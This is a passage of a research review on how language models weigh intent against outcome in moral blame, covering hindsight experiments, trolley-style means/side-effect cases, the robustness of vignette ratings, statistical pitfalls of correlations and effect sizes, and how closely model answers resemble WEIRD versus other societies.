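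In another experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń, each participant saw both endings before answering. This made people much more consistent. The effects on probability, recklessness and negligence became small (the largest was 0.26, for negligence), and only blame and punishment still depended noticeably on the ending. The models did not all follow suit:

| | Saw one ending | Saw both endings |
|---|---|---|
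| People | Harsher on five of six questions after a bad ending | Only small effects, except on blame and punishment |
| GPT-4 | Harsher on all six | Harsher only on blame and punishment |
| Claude 2.1 | Harsher on all six | Harsher on five, with larger effects on blame and punishment than before |
| Llama 2 Chat 70b | Harsher on all six | Larger effects than before on five of six |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Harsher only on the two questions about probability | No significant effects |

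GPT-4 responded much like the human participants, but more consistently. It put the probability of the bad result at 50% for both endings in all 99 valid trials, but still assigned more blame and punishment when the story ended badly. Cushman's two processes, one for judging the agent's state of mind and one for finding who is responsible for the harm, would produce the same pattern. For Claude 2.1, the effect on negligence fell from 5.77 to 1.73, while the effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37 and the effect on punishment roughly doubled. For Llama 2, seeing both endings mostly increased the contrast.

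Some of these results are unreliable. Gemini Pro gave fewer than 30 usable answers in each experiment, so its lack of significant effects means little. Llama 2 gave only 54 in the first experiment, and its two groups differed even in their initial estimates, which came before the ending. That difference must be due to chance or to discarding so many answers.

A model's overall similarity to people is a poor guide to how it weighs intent and outcome. In the experiment with both endings, every model's average answers correlated with people's at 0.82 or more, and Gemini Pro's at 0.95, even though the models reacted to the outcome very differently. The correlations may be high partly because some questions used a scale from 0 to 100 and others a scale from 1 to 7, so any model that keeps to the scales will give higher numbers on the same questions as people do.

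The experiment with one ending is probably the better guide for someone who asks a chatbot about a real accident, because people usually describe what happened, not what might have happened. For example, a user who asks "was I careless?" after a crash has already told the model how the drive ended.

Luck affected three of the four models more than it affected people, which counts against the idea that models simply overweight intent, as Westerners do. A model that exaggerated this Western tendency should have been less affected by luck than people are. The idea is plausible because about 90% of Llama 2's initial training data was in English, and people in Los Angeles gave intent far more weight than people on Yasawa Island did. We also can't cleanly separate the models' reaction to outcome from their view of the agent's mind. A model may blame John because a pedestrian is badly hurt, or because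 the injury leads it to rate him as more reckless, and we can't tell which from the blame rating alone. Almeida and colleagues describe a more general tendency in the models to exaggerate effects found in people, which fits the results for the chairman and the bad outcomes equally well.

### Luck and current models

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the closest recent test of outcome bias, does not involve moral judgment. It studied AI agents that write lessons from their past work and read them before the next job. Each of the 256 simulated tasks offered a choice between two tools. A log showed that one tool had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better or the worse tool, then succeeded or failed according to the script. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson, the log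 and the latest result, then picked a tool for the next run.

After the better tool failed through bad luck, the eleven models picked the worse one 11.6% of the time if they had read the lesson they wrote about the failure, but only 0.4% of the time if they had read an irrelevant note instead. Without the lesson, the bad result hardly affected their choice. The lesson had no comparable effect after the worse tool succeeded by luck.

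Bad luck affected the next decision of six models: Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and three Claude 5.5 models, Nakayashiki could show that the effect was below 10 percentage points, but not that it was zero.

The effect was also about four times as large when the log did not include a statement that failures were independent. Then a recent failure might be a sign that something is wrong with the tool, so avoiding that tool isn't clearly a mistake. Nobes and colleagues make a similar point about people, who take a bad accident as a sign that somebody was careless unless the story rules out carelessness. When Nakayashiki added an instruction to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, the models picked the worse tool 7.5% of the time instead of 11.6%.

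Choosing a poor tool is different from having a bad intention, so these figures can't stand in for moral judgments. They do suggest that the size of the outcome effects in 2023 is a poor guide to any particular model now. Hindsight still seems to matter in other settings. Nakayashiki cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models changed their judgments when they saw a complete clinical timeline.

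Recent studies of moral vignettes have mostly not varied the outcome. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, across several model families, when a model rates a vignette as more harmful, it also tends to rate it as more wrong and more deserving of punishment. The outcomes could explain this, but vignettes with worse outcomes may also involve worse intentions. Separating the two effects would require changing only the ending of the same story.

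### Harm as a means

Someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pulling a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. That death is a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. If someone instead pushes a person in front of the trolley to stop it, the plan works only if that person is hit. One person dies and five live in both cases, so the number of deaths can't explain a difference in verdict. Intent might explain it, because whoever pushes intends the person to be hit, while whoever pulls the switch only foresees the death on the side track.

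Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 62 moral dilemmas from four papers and asked 25 people whether the action in each was permissible. They estimated the influence of each story feature by taking the average share of "yes" answers in stories with it and subtracting the average share in stories without it. People were more willing to permit a harm that was a side effect than one that was a means to an end. None of the models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, Claude v1 and GPT-4, showed a clear preference.

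These results don't establish that the models ignored intent. The 62 stories differ in many ways besides the role of the harm, and a modest preference would be hard to detect with so few of them. The models also matched people poorly in general. Nie and colleagues sorted the answers to each story into yes, no and ambiguous, and GPT-4, the best model, agreed with people on 42% of the moral stories. People's answers were ambiguous for 29 of the 62, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have agreed with them on 47%.

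*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) controlled the stories much more tightly. GPT-4 filled in templates to produce sets of eight versions that differ only in specified ways. In one set, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which will temporarily deprive residents of a popular recreational space. The loss is either a means to better facilities or a side effect of getting them. It is either avoidable or bound to happen anyway because the city has ordered construction work. Noor either renovates the park herself or fails to stop a colleague from doing so.

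A hundred people rated how permissible Noor's conduct was and whether she intended the bad result, across ten such sets with mild harms. They rated the conduct as less permissible and the harm as more intended when the harm was a means to an end. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern.

GPT-4 showed no clear preference in one study and a consistent one in the other. The wording may explain this difference. In the version where the harm is a means, the text includes the phrase "As a means to", whereas a reader of an ordinary dilemma has to work out whether the harm is a means or a side effect. GPT-4 could not reliably keep the two apart when writing the stories, so Fränken and colleagues had to produce each type separately.

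Surprisingly, people's ratings of intention in this experiment depended more on whether the harm was avoidable (a difference of 0.33) than on whether it was a means (0.19). People were less inclined to think Noor intended the loss if the city was going to dig up the park anyway. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 also rated avoidable harms as more intended. As in the chairman story, a fact outside the agent's mind changed the intent that people and models attributed to the agent.

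People who saw more intention in a story also tended to find the conduct less permissible. The models' ratings showed the same link, but it was weaker. This is another reason to doubt that models of that generation simply gave intent more weight than people do. Some of the weakness may be noise, though, because the averages for Claude 2.1 rest on only five responses per story.

How a harm comes about still affects newer models' choices. *CORDA* (2026) instructed models to apply a utilitarian rule and sacrifice one person to save five. The models followed the rule more readily when it meant pulling a switch than when it meant killing a patient for transplants. Sensitivity to intent could explain this, because the transplant case uses the victim as a means. But that case is also more direct and involves doctors killing a patient, so the comparison can't show which difference affected the models'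 choices.

### What the patient could have known

Intent includes both what an agent wanted and what the agent believed would happen. In Cushman's experiments, belief mattered more, and there is better evidence on how current models weigh it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested twelve models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of nineteen configurations.

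The vignettes concern two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behavior, while Patient B used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. In the first version, B knew this could cause kidney failure. In the second, B didn't know but could easily have found out, and most people in the community knew. In the third, B didn't know and had no easy way of finding out, and most people in the community didn't know either.

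What B knew or could have known barely affected human ratings of B's responsibility, which came from an earlier study. The models rated B as much less responsible, and much less at fault for not getting the kidney, when B had no way of knowing. On every question, nearly every configuration was more sensitive than people to B's knowledge.

The models' ratings depended on whether B had a fair chance to learn of the risk. They rated B about the same whether B knew the risk or could easily have known it, even though B's beliefs differ between those two versions. This is closer to a legal standard of negligence than to a concern with what someone was actually thinking, although the overall pattern looks at first like overweighting the agent's state of mind. When a person or an AI had wrongly told B that the behavior was safe, the models rated B about as leniently as a patient who couldn't have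 known the risk.

The human results are also odd. Cushman's volunteers gave the agent's beliefs a lot of weight, but participants in the kidney study almost ignored what B knew. The kidney study's participants may think differently about people who damage their own health, or they may not have believed that anyone could be unaware that heavy drinking is dangerous. They were also mostly Western and educated, so the gap between models and people here is not a difference between Western and non-Western judgments.

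Hosseini and colleagues then asked who should get the kidney. About 68% of people gave it to Patient A. Models without extended reasoning did so 25% of the time and models with it only 9% of the time, and most of their other answers were to choose at random. Yet in a related set of vignettes, the models rated patients as responsible for their behavior to almost exactly the same degree as people did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale). With extended reasoning, most of the models rated responsibility higher but were no more likely to base the decision on it. The models also gave higher unfairness ratings than people did to deciding on the basis of B's past behavior.

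Cushman found that the outcome counts differently when people are asked about punishment instead of wrongness. Similarly, the patient's conduct counts for much less in these models' answers when the question is about allocation instead of responsibility. A user who asks whether someone is responsible may therefore get a very different impression of the same model than a user who asks what should happen to that person.

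### Failed attempts

No published study appears to have tested models released in 2025 or 2026 on all four combinations of intent and outcome. The main gap is the failed attempt, where someone intends harm but none occurs. The chairman's program always has the effect he was told about, Noor's park always closes, and Patient B's kidneys always fail. Kneer and Skoczeń varied the outcome but kept the agent's state of mind the same. The students tested by Gan and colleagues judged attempted harm more harshly than accidental harm, but there is no equivalent comparison for any current model, and one is needed to tell whether a model's intent share is above or below 0.5.

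The largest recent set of stories about blame has the same gap, because all of its stories end badly. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, put 7,639 questions in English and Chinese to 32 models. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them, but the platoon leader and the soldier under his command do. The platoon leader picks that building anyway, and the strike injures the workers. The model has to rate each man's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as two psychology experts 58% of the time.

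Yu and colleagues also studied the internal activity of five small open models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether the person in the story had acted deliberately. Then, just before the model gave its rating, they shifted its activity along the direction the classifier had learned. In the middle and later layers of all five models, strengthening the signal tended to raise ratings of responsibility and blame, and weakening it tended to lower them. Shifts in random directions did not work as well. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the signal themselves and saw the ratings change.

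But "intention" in this study means only that someone performed the act on purpose, whatever they expected to come of it. In that sense, the general intends the strike. Grace also puts the powder in the coffee on purpose in all four versions of her story, so this kind of intention can't distinguish deliberate poisoning from an accident. That depends on whether she expects the powder to do harm. Yu and colleagues also tested a signal for foreknowledge, and its influence was less consistent. It affected both responsibility and blame in the two Llama models, but only responsibility in the two Qwen models.

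## How far can the models' vignette scores be trusted?

A model's ratings show how it weighs intent and outcome only if they stay much the same when the stories are reworded. The ratings must also depend on what happens in a story, not just on how closely its text resembles something in the training data. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and neither fully holds. Common ways of summarising the ratings also cause problems.

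### The same conflict in other words

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examines an experiment about self-driving cars whose brakes fail. In each dilemma, the model answers "Case 1" or "Case 2" to choose who dies. Researchers use thousands of these choices to estimate how strongly it favours, for example, the young over the old. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all the preferences of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. With the new labels, it nearly always picked (B) or gave no valid answer.

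A model that always picked (B) wrongly seemed to have preferences because the original experiment had distributed the options unevenly. For example, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group about three times out of four, so a habit of answering "Case 1" looked like concern for the number of lives.

Oh and Demberg then generated balanced dilemmas and put them to four open models in 16 formats, which varied the labels, order, punctuation and small details of the instructions. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. Llama 3 8B did so for 1.3%, and the two smallest models for almost none.

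The figure for the largest model is less bad than it sounds, since a coin tossed 16 times would land on the same side every time in only about 0.003% of cases. Some of the model's preferences also stayed the same despite the changes. For dilemmas that differed in a single respect, Oh and Demberg checked whether three differently formatted prompts all produced the same choice. Random answers would fail this test 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B failed it 16% of the time when choosing between people and pets, 22% between more and fewer lives, and 70% between men and women. So the model had a few fairly stable preferences, but its answers to other questions depended largely on the format.

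Everyday conflicts are closer to the vignettes about intent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault. The researchers then changed the text of the posts or the way they asked the question, without changing the underlying conflict.

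| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| Trivial details of the post | 7.5% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model explains before it gives a verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to the system message, apart from the post | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all, only the post | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed the models' answers no more than repeating the question did. Retelling the story changed them much more, especially in the third person (27.3%). Psychologists' vignettes are usually in the third person, like the story about Grace's coffee, while people who ask a chatbot for advice usually tell their own story. A weighting measured on one kind of text may therefore not apply to the other.

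The 55% is partly an artefact of sorting free-form answers into categories, since two human annotators agreed on the category only 66% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on whether an answer blamed the narrator at all. But the shift was too large to dismiss. The share of verdicts that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2% when the prompt didn't ask for a judgment. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not clearly steadier, with 19.4% of their verdicts changing. Since van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't show people the retold versions, we don't know how many verdicts people would have changed.

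The instability is concentrated in close calls. About half of the verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed when the text changed, compared with 8.9% of those that blamed the other person. Oh and Demberg likewise found their models much more consistent when one option killed people and the other spared them. This makes an intent share harder to measure. Deliberate poisoning and harmless coffee are easy cases, but the share depends most on accidental and attempted harm, where a model's verdicts are most likely to change.

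Researchers can reduce the problem by paraphrasing each story several times, rotating the labels and the order of the options, and averaging the results. The two-by-two design also helps, because a format that adds half a point to all four ratings doesn't change the intent and outcome effects. Those effects do change if a format makes the model more lenient only towards accidents, so it is worth calculating the intent share separately for each wording to see how much it varies.

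### Familiar stories

Many vignettes were in journals and on websites long before the models that rate them existed. In 2023 Danica Dillion and others reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's on 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology papers. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the match depended on the model's familiarity with the text. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

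People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points per scenario. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, was only slightly closer to the human figure, at 1.25.

Several of the edits changed what the agent was trying to do:

| Original and altered purpose | People | GPT-4o-mini |
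|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner / for its key | 3.36 / −0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |

The beard story nearly isolates intent, because the elder loses his beard either way. Changing the purpose shifted people's ratings by 3.42 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.08. In the briefcase story, the model's rating rose slightly when the finder stopped looking for the owner.

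Dillion, Liu and colleagues replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (2026) that some of the altered scenarios are close to nonsense. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another an elevator door closes on an elderly mosquito. Participants found the altered scenarios more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them, so the human averages were a less reliable standard for judging the models. The models' ratings were 1.08 points further from people's on the altered scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion and disagreement reduced this difference to 0.44 points, which could be due to chance.

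Dillion and colleagues also rewrote 72 scenarios, changing the help or harm done, the victim's vulnerability and the agent's intention while making sure the scenarios still made sense. The ratings of four models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, correlated with those of 727 Americans at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new scenarios and 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* reports that GPT-4 correlated with people at 0.96 on an experiment about deception that was still an unpublished manuscript when Almeida and colleagues used it, so a model doesn't need to have seen a story to match people on it.

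This answers the strongest version of the criticism, that models only react to familiar strings of words. It doesn't explain the beard or the prisoners, because nothing about those sentences is confusing. The adjusted gap of 0.44 is also very uncertain, since it rests on 30 scenarios and the data are compatible with anything from −0.21 to 1.08. The correlations for the new scenarios pool changes of intention with changes of harm, help and vulnerability, so a model could do well on them while responding weakly to intention. New stories are necessary, but it is more informative to compare how far an edit moves the model's rating with how far the same edit moves people's.

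### One respondent, a hundred times

Researchers often ask a model the same question 100 times and treat the answers like those of 100 people. People disagree, though, and models mostly repeat themselves. Almeida and colleagues compared the standard deviations, which measure how far individual answers typically lie from their average:

| Experiment | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the chairman who harms the environment | 1.32 | 0.30 on average |
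| Praise for the chairman who helps it | 1.41 | 0.77 on average |
| Is it permissible to deceive? | 0.53 | GPT-4 0.16, Gemini Pro 0.30 |
| Hindsight, one ending shown | 1.62 | 0.88 on average |
| Did someone break a rule? | 1.58 | 1.36 on average |

Earlier work on GPT-3 called this the "correct answer" effect, in which a model answers a debatable question almost as uniformly as people would answer an arithmetic question. Claude 2.1, for instance, rated the helpful chairman's praise at exactly 3 every time. But the models' answers about broken rules varied nearly as much as people's, and GPT-4's answers about whether someone had given valid consent varied more than people's.

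The pattern appears in other studies too. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* compares models' answers to a trolley problem with those of bilingual students whose first language was Persian. Of the students, 27% would push a man in front of the trolley, 34% would flip a switch and 39% would do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch.

A narrow spread inflates Cohen's d, as it did in the hindsight experiment with one ending. Suppose a bad outcome raises blame by exactly one point for people and for models, and take the spreads from that experiment:

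- People: $d = 1/1.62 \approx 0.62$
- Models: $d = 1/0.88 \approx 1.14$

With the spreads for blaming the chairman, the same one-point difference would give a d of 0.76 for people and 3.33 for models, even though the weight of the outcome hasn't changed. The spread of a model's answers also depends partly on its "temperature", which sets how random its output is. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 to get more varied answers. A higher temperature will usually shrink d, so a standardised effect partly reflects the experimenter's choice of temperature.

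Statistical significance has the same weakness. If a model gives 100 answers to each of two stories with a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.05 points is statistically significant, although it would hardly matter. Raw differences avoid both problems, and published papers should report them alongside the standardised ones. The intent share uses raw averages, so a narrow spread alone doesn't distort it.

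However, using only part of the scale can distort a model's scores. In a study led by Matthew Grizzard, two OpenAI models rated 60 situations that 940 people had also rated. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), one model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Some of this difference may arise because an average over many people can take almost any decimal value, while a single answer tends to be a round number. But identical scores hide differences that people see between situations. The models also rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. If a model already rates attempted harm near the bottom of the scale, a bad outcome can't lower the rating much, as with the Beijing students.

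Dillion and colleagues suggest that newer models may no longer have this tendency, because the ratings of GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-32B were on average neither higher nor lower than people's. But that result can't show whether the tendency is gone, since a model that rates good acts too high and bad acts too low can have an average error of zero.

To correct the narrow spread, they ask the model directly what proportion of people would choose each answer. This usually came closer to the real distribution than asking the same question 500 times. It helps predict a survey, but it changes the question from how blameworthy Grace is to how blameworthy Americans would find her. A model could predict Americans' answers well and still judge Grace differently when a user asks for its own verdict.

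### High correlation, different weights

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most evaluations check whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. A correlation is a common way to measure the match. It can be high even when the model weighs intent and outcome the opposite way from people, as these invented ratings from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible) show:

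| Version | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 6 | 6 |
| Accidental harm | 4 | 3 |
| Attempted harm | 3 | 4 |
| Intentional harm | 1 | 1 |

For people, the intent effect is 3 and the outcome effect is 2, so the intent share is 0.6. For the model, the two effects are swapped and the share is 0.4. People rate a failed poisoning as worse than a fatal accident, and the model does the reverse. But the correlation between the two columns is still $12/13 \approx 0.92$, because people and the model agree on the easy cases at either end of the scale. Adding four more stories on which they agree completely, two rated 7 and two rated 1, raises it to 0.98. The correlations in the studies by Schröder and Dillion are no higher than this for the original scenarios, and those scenarios also mix plainly good acts with plainly bad ones.

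A high correlation can also hide real cultural differences. On the good-or-bad question, the intent share was 0.41 for Yasawans and 0.67 for North Americans. If the effects of intent and outcome are additive, each group's four average ratings would still correlate with the other's at about 0.87. A model's ratings could therefore correlate with North Americans' at about 0.87 even if the model weighed intent as Yasawans do.

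In Almeida and colleagues' experiment on causes, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector, although Billy's boss has told him to stay away. Participants call Billy more of a cause when he was forbidden to be there than when he was allowed if the detector needs two people to trigger it, but less of a cause if one person is enough. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.68, the best of the four models, but it called the forbidden Billy more of a cause in both situations. Claude 2.1's correlation was −0.01, yet its ratings shifted in the same directions as people's, although the shift in the one-person case was small enough to be chance. Judged by correlation, GPT-4 therefore looks more human than Claude 2.1, even though Claude 2.1 came closer to the human pattern that the experiment was designed to test.

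A correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the ratings are. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people in Dillion and colleagues' study (0.97), but Qwen-3-32B's ratings were closer to people's, with a typical error of about 0.75 points compared with GPT-5's 1.0. Grizzard's team found clear gaps between model and human ratings in 52 of 60 situations despite a high correlation. Small gaps are not necessarily a failing, because when Dillion and colleagues split their human sample in half, the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points.

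Models and people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared people and several models on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the human majority, but they cited harm, safety, respect and justice more often than people did, and promises, trust and the details of the situation less often. The paper concludes that in such cases a model can notice what is morally salient and still miss exactly how a duty relates to an excuse. Lack of intent is one such excuse. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so they are weaker evidence of how it weighs intent against outcome than seeing how its verdict changes when the story is changed.

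Comparing the effects themselves is a better test than correlating verdicts. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* does this for self-driving cars. It estimates how much each of nine factors, such as age or the number of lives, influences a model's choices, then calculates the overall distance from the human estimates. The closest model, a version of GPT-4, was at a distance of 0.6. Most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models were at 0.9 to 1.0, and Claude 3 Opus was at 1.2. The same calculation gives 1.4 for the invented example above, a clear discrepancy. The overall distance doesn't show which factor the model overweights, so a study of intent should also report the intent and outcome effects separately.

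Those effects can change with what else is in the conversation, as they did in the hindsight experiments, so researchers should present the versions both separately and side by side. Presenting them side by side shows whether the outcome still affects a model's judgment when the two agents clearly differ only in luck.

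## Whose judgments do the models' answers resemble most?

Nobody appears to have given language models the stories that Barrett and colleagues used in ten societies, or the versions that McNamara and colleagues used in Fiji, and compared the models' weighting of intent with each society's. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) is the nearest study. It collected ratings of moral vignettes in nine languages, but varied how explicitly the stories referred to institutions, not the characters' intentions. The claim that models weigh intent as Westerners do is therefore an inference from questionnaires about values, on which models usually answer most like people in Western or rich countries. This inference depends on judgments of accidents following the same pattern.

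### One model and 65 nations

The best-known evidence comes from Atari, Xue and colleagues, in *Which Humans?*. They used the World Values Survey (WVS), which asks representative samples of adults about religion, trust, politics, family and morals. Its seventh round, which ran from 2017 to 2022, gave them answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. They put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and had 262 variables left after cleaning the data. The main analysis then had three steps:

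1. For each nation, they correlated the average human answers with GPT's answers across all the variables. This gives one number per nation for how closely GPT follows its people.
2. They looked up each nation's cultural distance from the United States on a published scale, which covered 49 of the 65 nations.
3. They correlated these two sets of numbers and got −0.70. The greater a nation's cultural distance from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled its people's.

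The −0.70 is based on 49 data points, one for each nation. The paper's abstract links the figure to cognitive tasks, but it comes from the survey. The correlation shows how consistently the resemblance declines with distance, but not how large the decline is. It could still have been −0.70 if the numbers from the first step had all fallen between 0.60 and 0.65. It also doesn't single out the United States, because a model that answered like Canadians would probably produce a similar figure.

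A separate analysis grouped nations by their answers. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, then to those of a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of nations such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. A nation's GDP per person (on a logarithmic scale) predicted its similarity to GPT even better than cultural distance did, with a correlation of 0.85.

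Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a task that doesn't involve opinions, in which it had to choose which two of three words, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together. People in WEIRD societies tend to pick hair and beard, which are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pick hair and shampoo, which are used together. GPT's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This is useful evidence because weighing intent is also more a habit of thought than an opinion, though sorting words is a very different task from blaming someone.

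### Other models, other questions

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, put WVS questions to five models and examined each letter of WEIRD separately. They ranked countries by how similar their people's answers were to each model's, and again by a measure of each letter, such as average years of schooling for "educated". The table shows how well the two kinds of ranking agree, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

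| Model | Western | Educated | Industrialised | Rich | Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

All the correlations are positive, but none is large. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means that for two random countries, the more democratic one's judgments are closer to GPT-3.5's about 71% of the time. For wealth, the figure is under 60%, compared with 50% by chance. BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages, has the weakest link to Western countries.

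Wealth matters little in this study, but it was the strongest predictor of closeness to the model in *Whose Values Prevail?*, by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues. That paper compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with 64 countries and territories on 47 questions about social values, and put all five WEIRD traits into one regression. Being Western was the second-strongest predictor, and the other three traits (being educated, industrialized and democratic) had no detectable effect of their own. The model also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. The two studies used different questions and statistics, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear what "WEIRD" resemblance consists of.

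Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested newer models in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2026). They had each model estimate the percentage of people choosing each answer to 144 WVS questions, then scored from 0 to 1 how closely the estimates matched actual answers in 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored from 0.79 for Egypt to 0.90 for the United States, with Chile almost as high.

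They also checked whether each country was closer to DeepSeek-R1 or to the average of all the human answers, which is a stricter test than finding the country closest to the model. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were closer to the human average, so their high scores may come more from their people giving typical answers than from any special likeness to the model. The United States was about equally close to both, and only some developed countries were clearly closer to the model.

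A model's country of origin seems to make little difference. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One had 19 WVS questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. The other was the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them.

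All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, their similarity to American respondents was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models.

Much of the difference on the MFQ-2 came from care, which Americans and the models rated above everything else and Chinese respondents rated about average. On the WVS, much of it came from homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them.

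On the MFQ-2, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so even a model that matched the Chinese average exactly would have appeared to lean slightly towards Americans. Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models leaned towards Americans by much more than this, so the effect explains only a small part of the result.

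Aksoy (2024, *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*) gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model in eight languages, 100 times in each. The scores differed between languages and between models, and Aksoy found no sign that the models applied one set of English norms everywhere. For six of the languages, Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people per language. The models matched people most consistently in English and differed more from them in Arabic and Japanese.

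With the six languages pooled, GPT-4o-mini did not differ detectably from people on loyalty and authority, but it did on the other four foundations. Pooling can hide errors, however, because a model that is too high in Arabic and too low in Japanese may look right on average.

The subject of the question also matters. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 actions were, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the languages in which interviewers had asked people in each country, and ran each question ten times per language. They then compared the averages with those from the WVS and its European counterpart. Overall agreement was highest in English-speaking and Western European countries, but the pattern differed across four groups of actions:

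- **Tax cheating, fare dodging, bribes and false benefit claims.** The model condemned these almost equally in every language, and more harshly than people do in most countries.
- **Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex.** The model's answers stayed close to those of WEIRD countries, whatever the language.
- **Suicide, prostitution and the death penalty.** The model was more accepting than people outside the WEIRD countries, but leaned in no consistent direction within them.
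- **Political violence.** The model was generally more accepting than people, and its answers varied more between countries than theirs did.

Vicario and colleagues describe the model as more restrictive on the second group than people outside the WEIRD countries. But they also report that WEIRD countries are more accepting, so if the model's answers fall in the WEIRD range, the model should be less restrictive than people elsewhere.

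GPT-4o-mini resembles WEIRD countries on sex and bioethics, but it is stricter than nearly everyone on taxes and bribes. Its overall closeness to the West across the 13 actions doesn't show how it would judge another action, let alone the same action done by accident.

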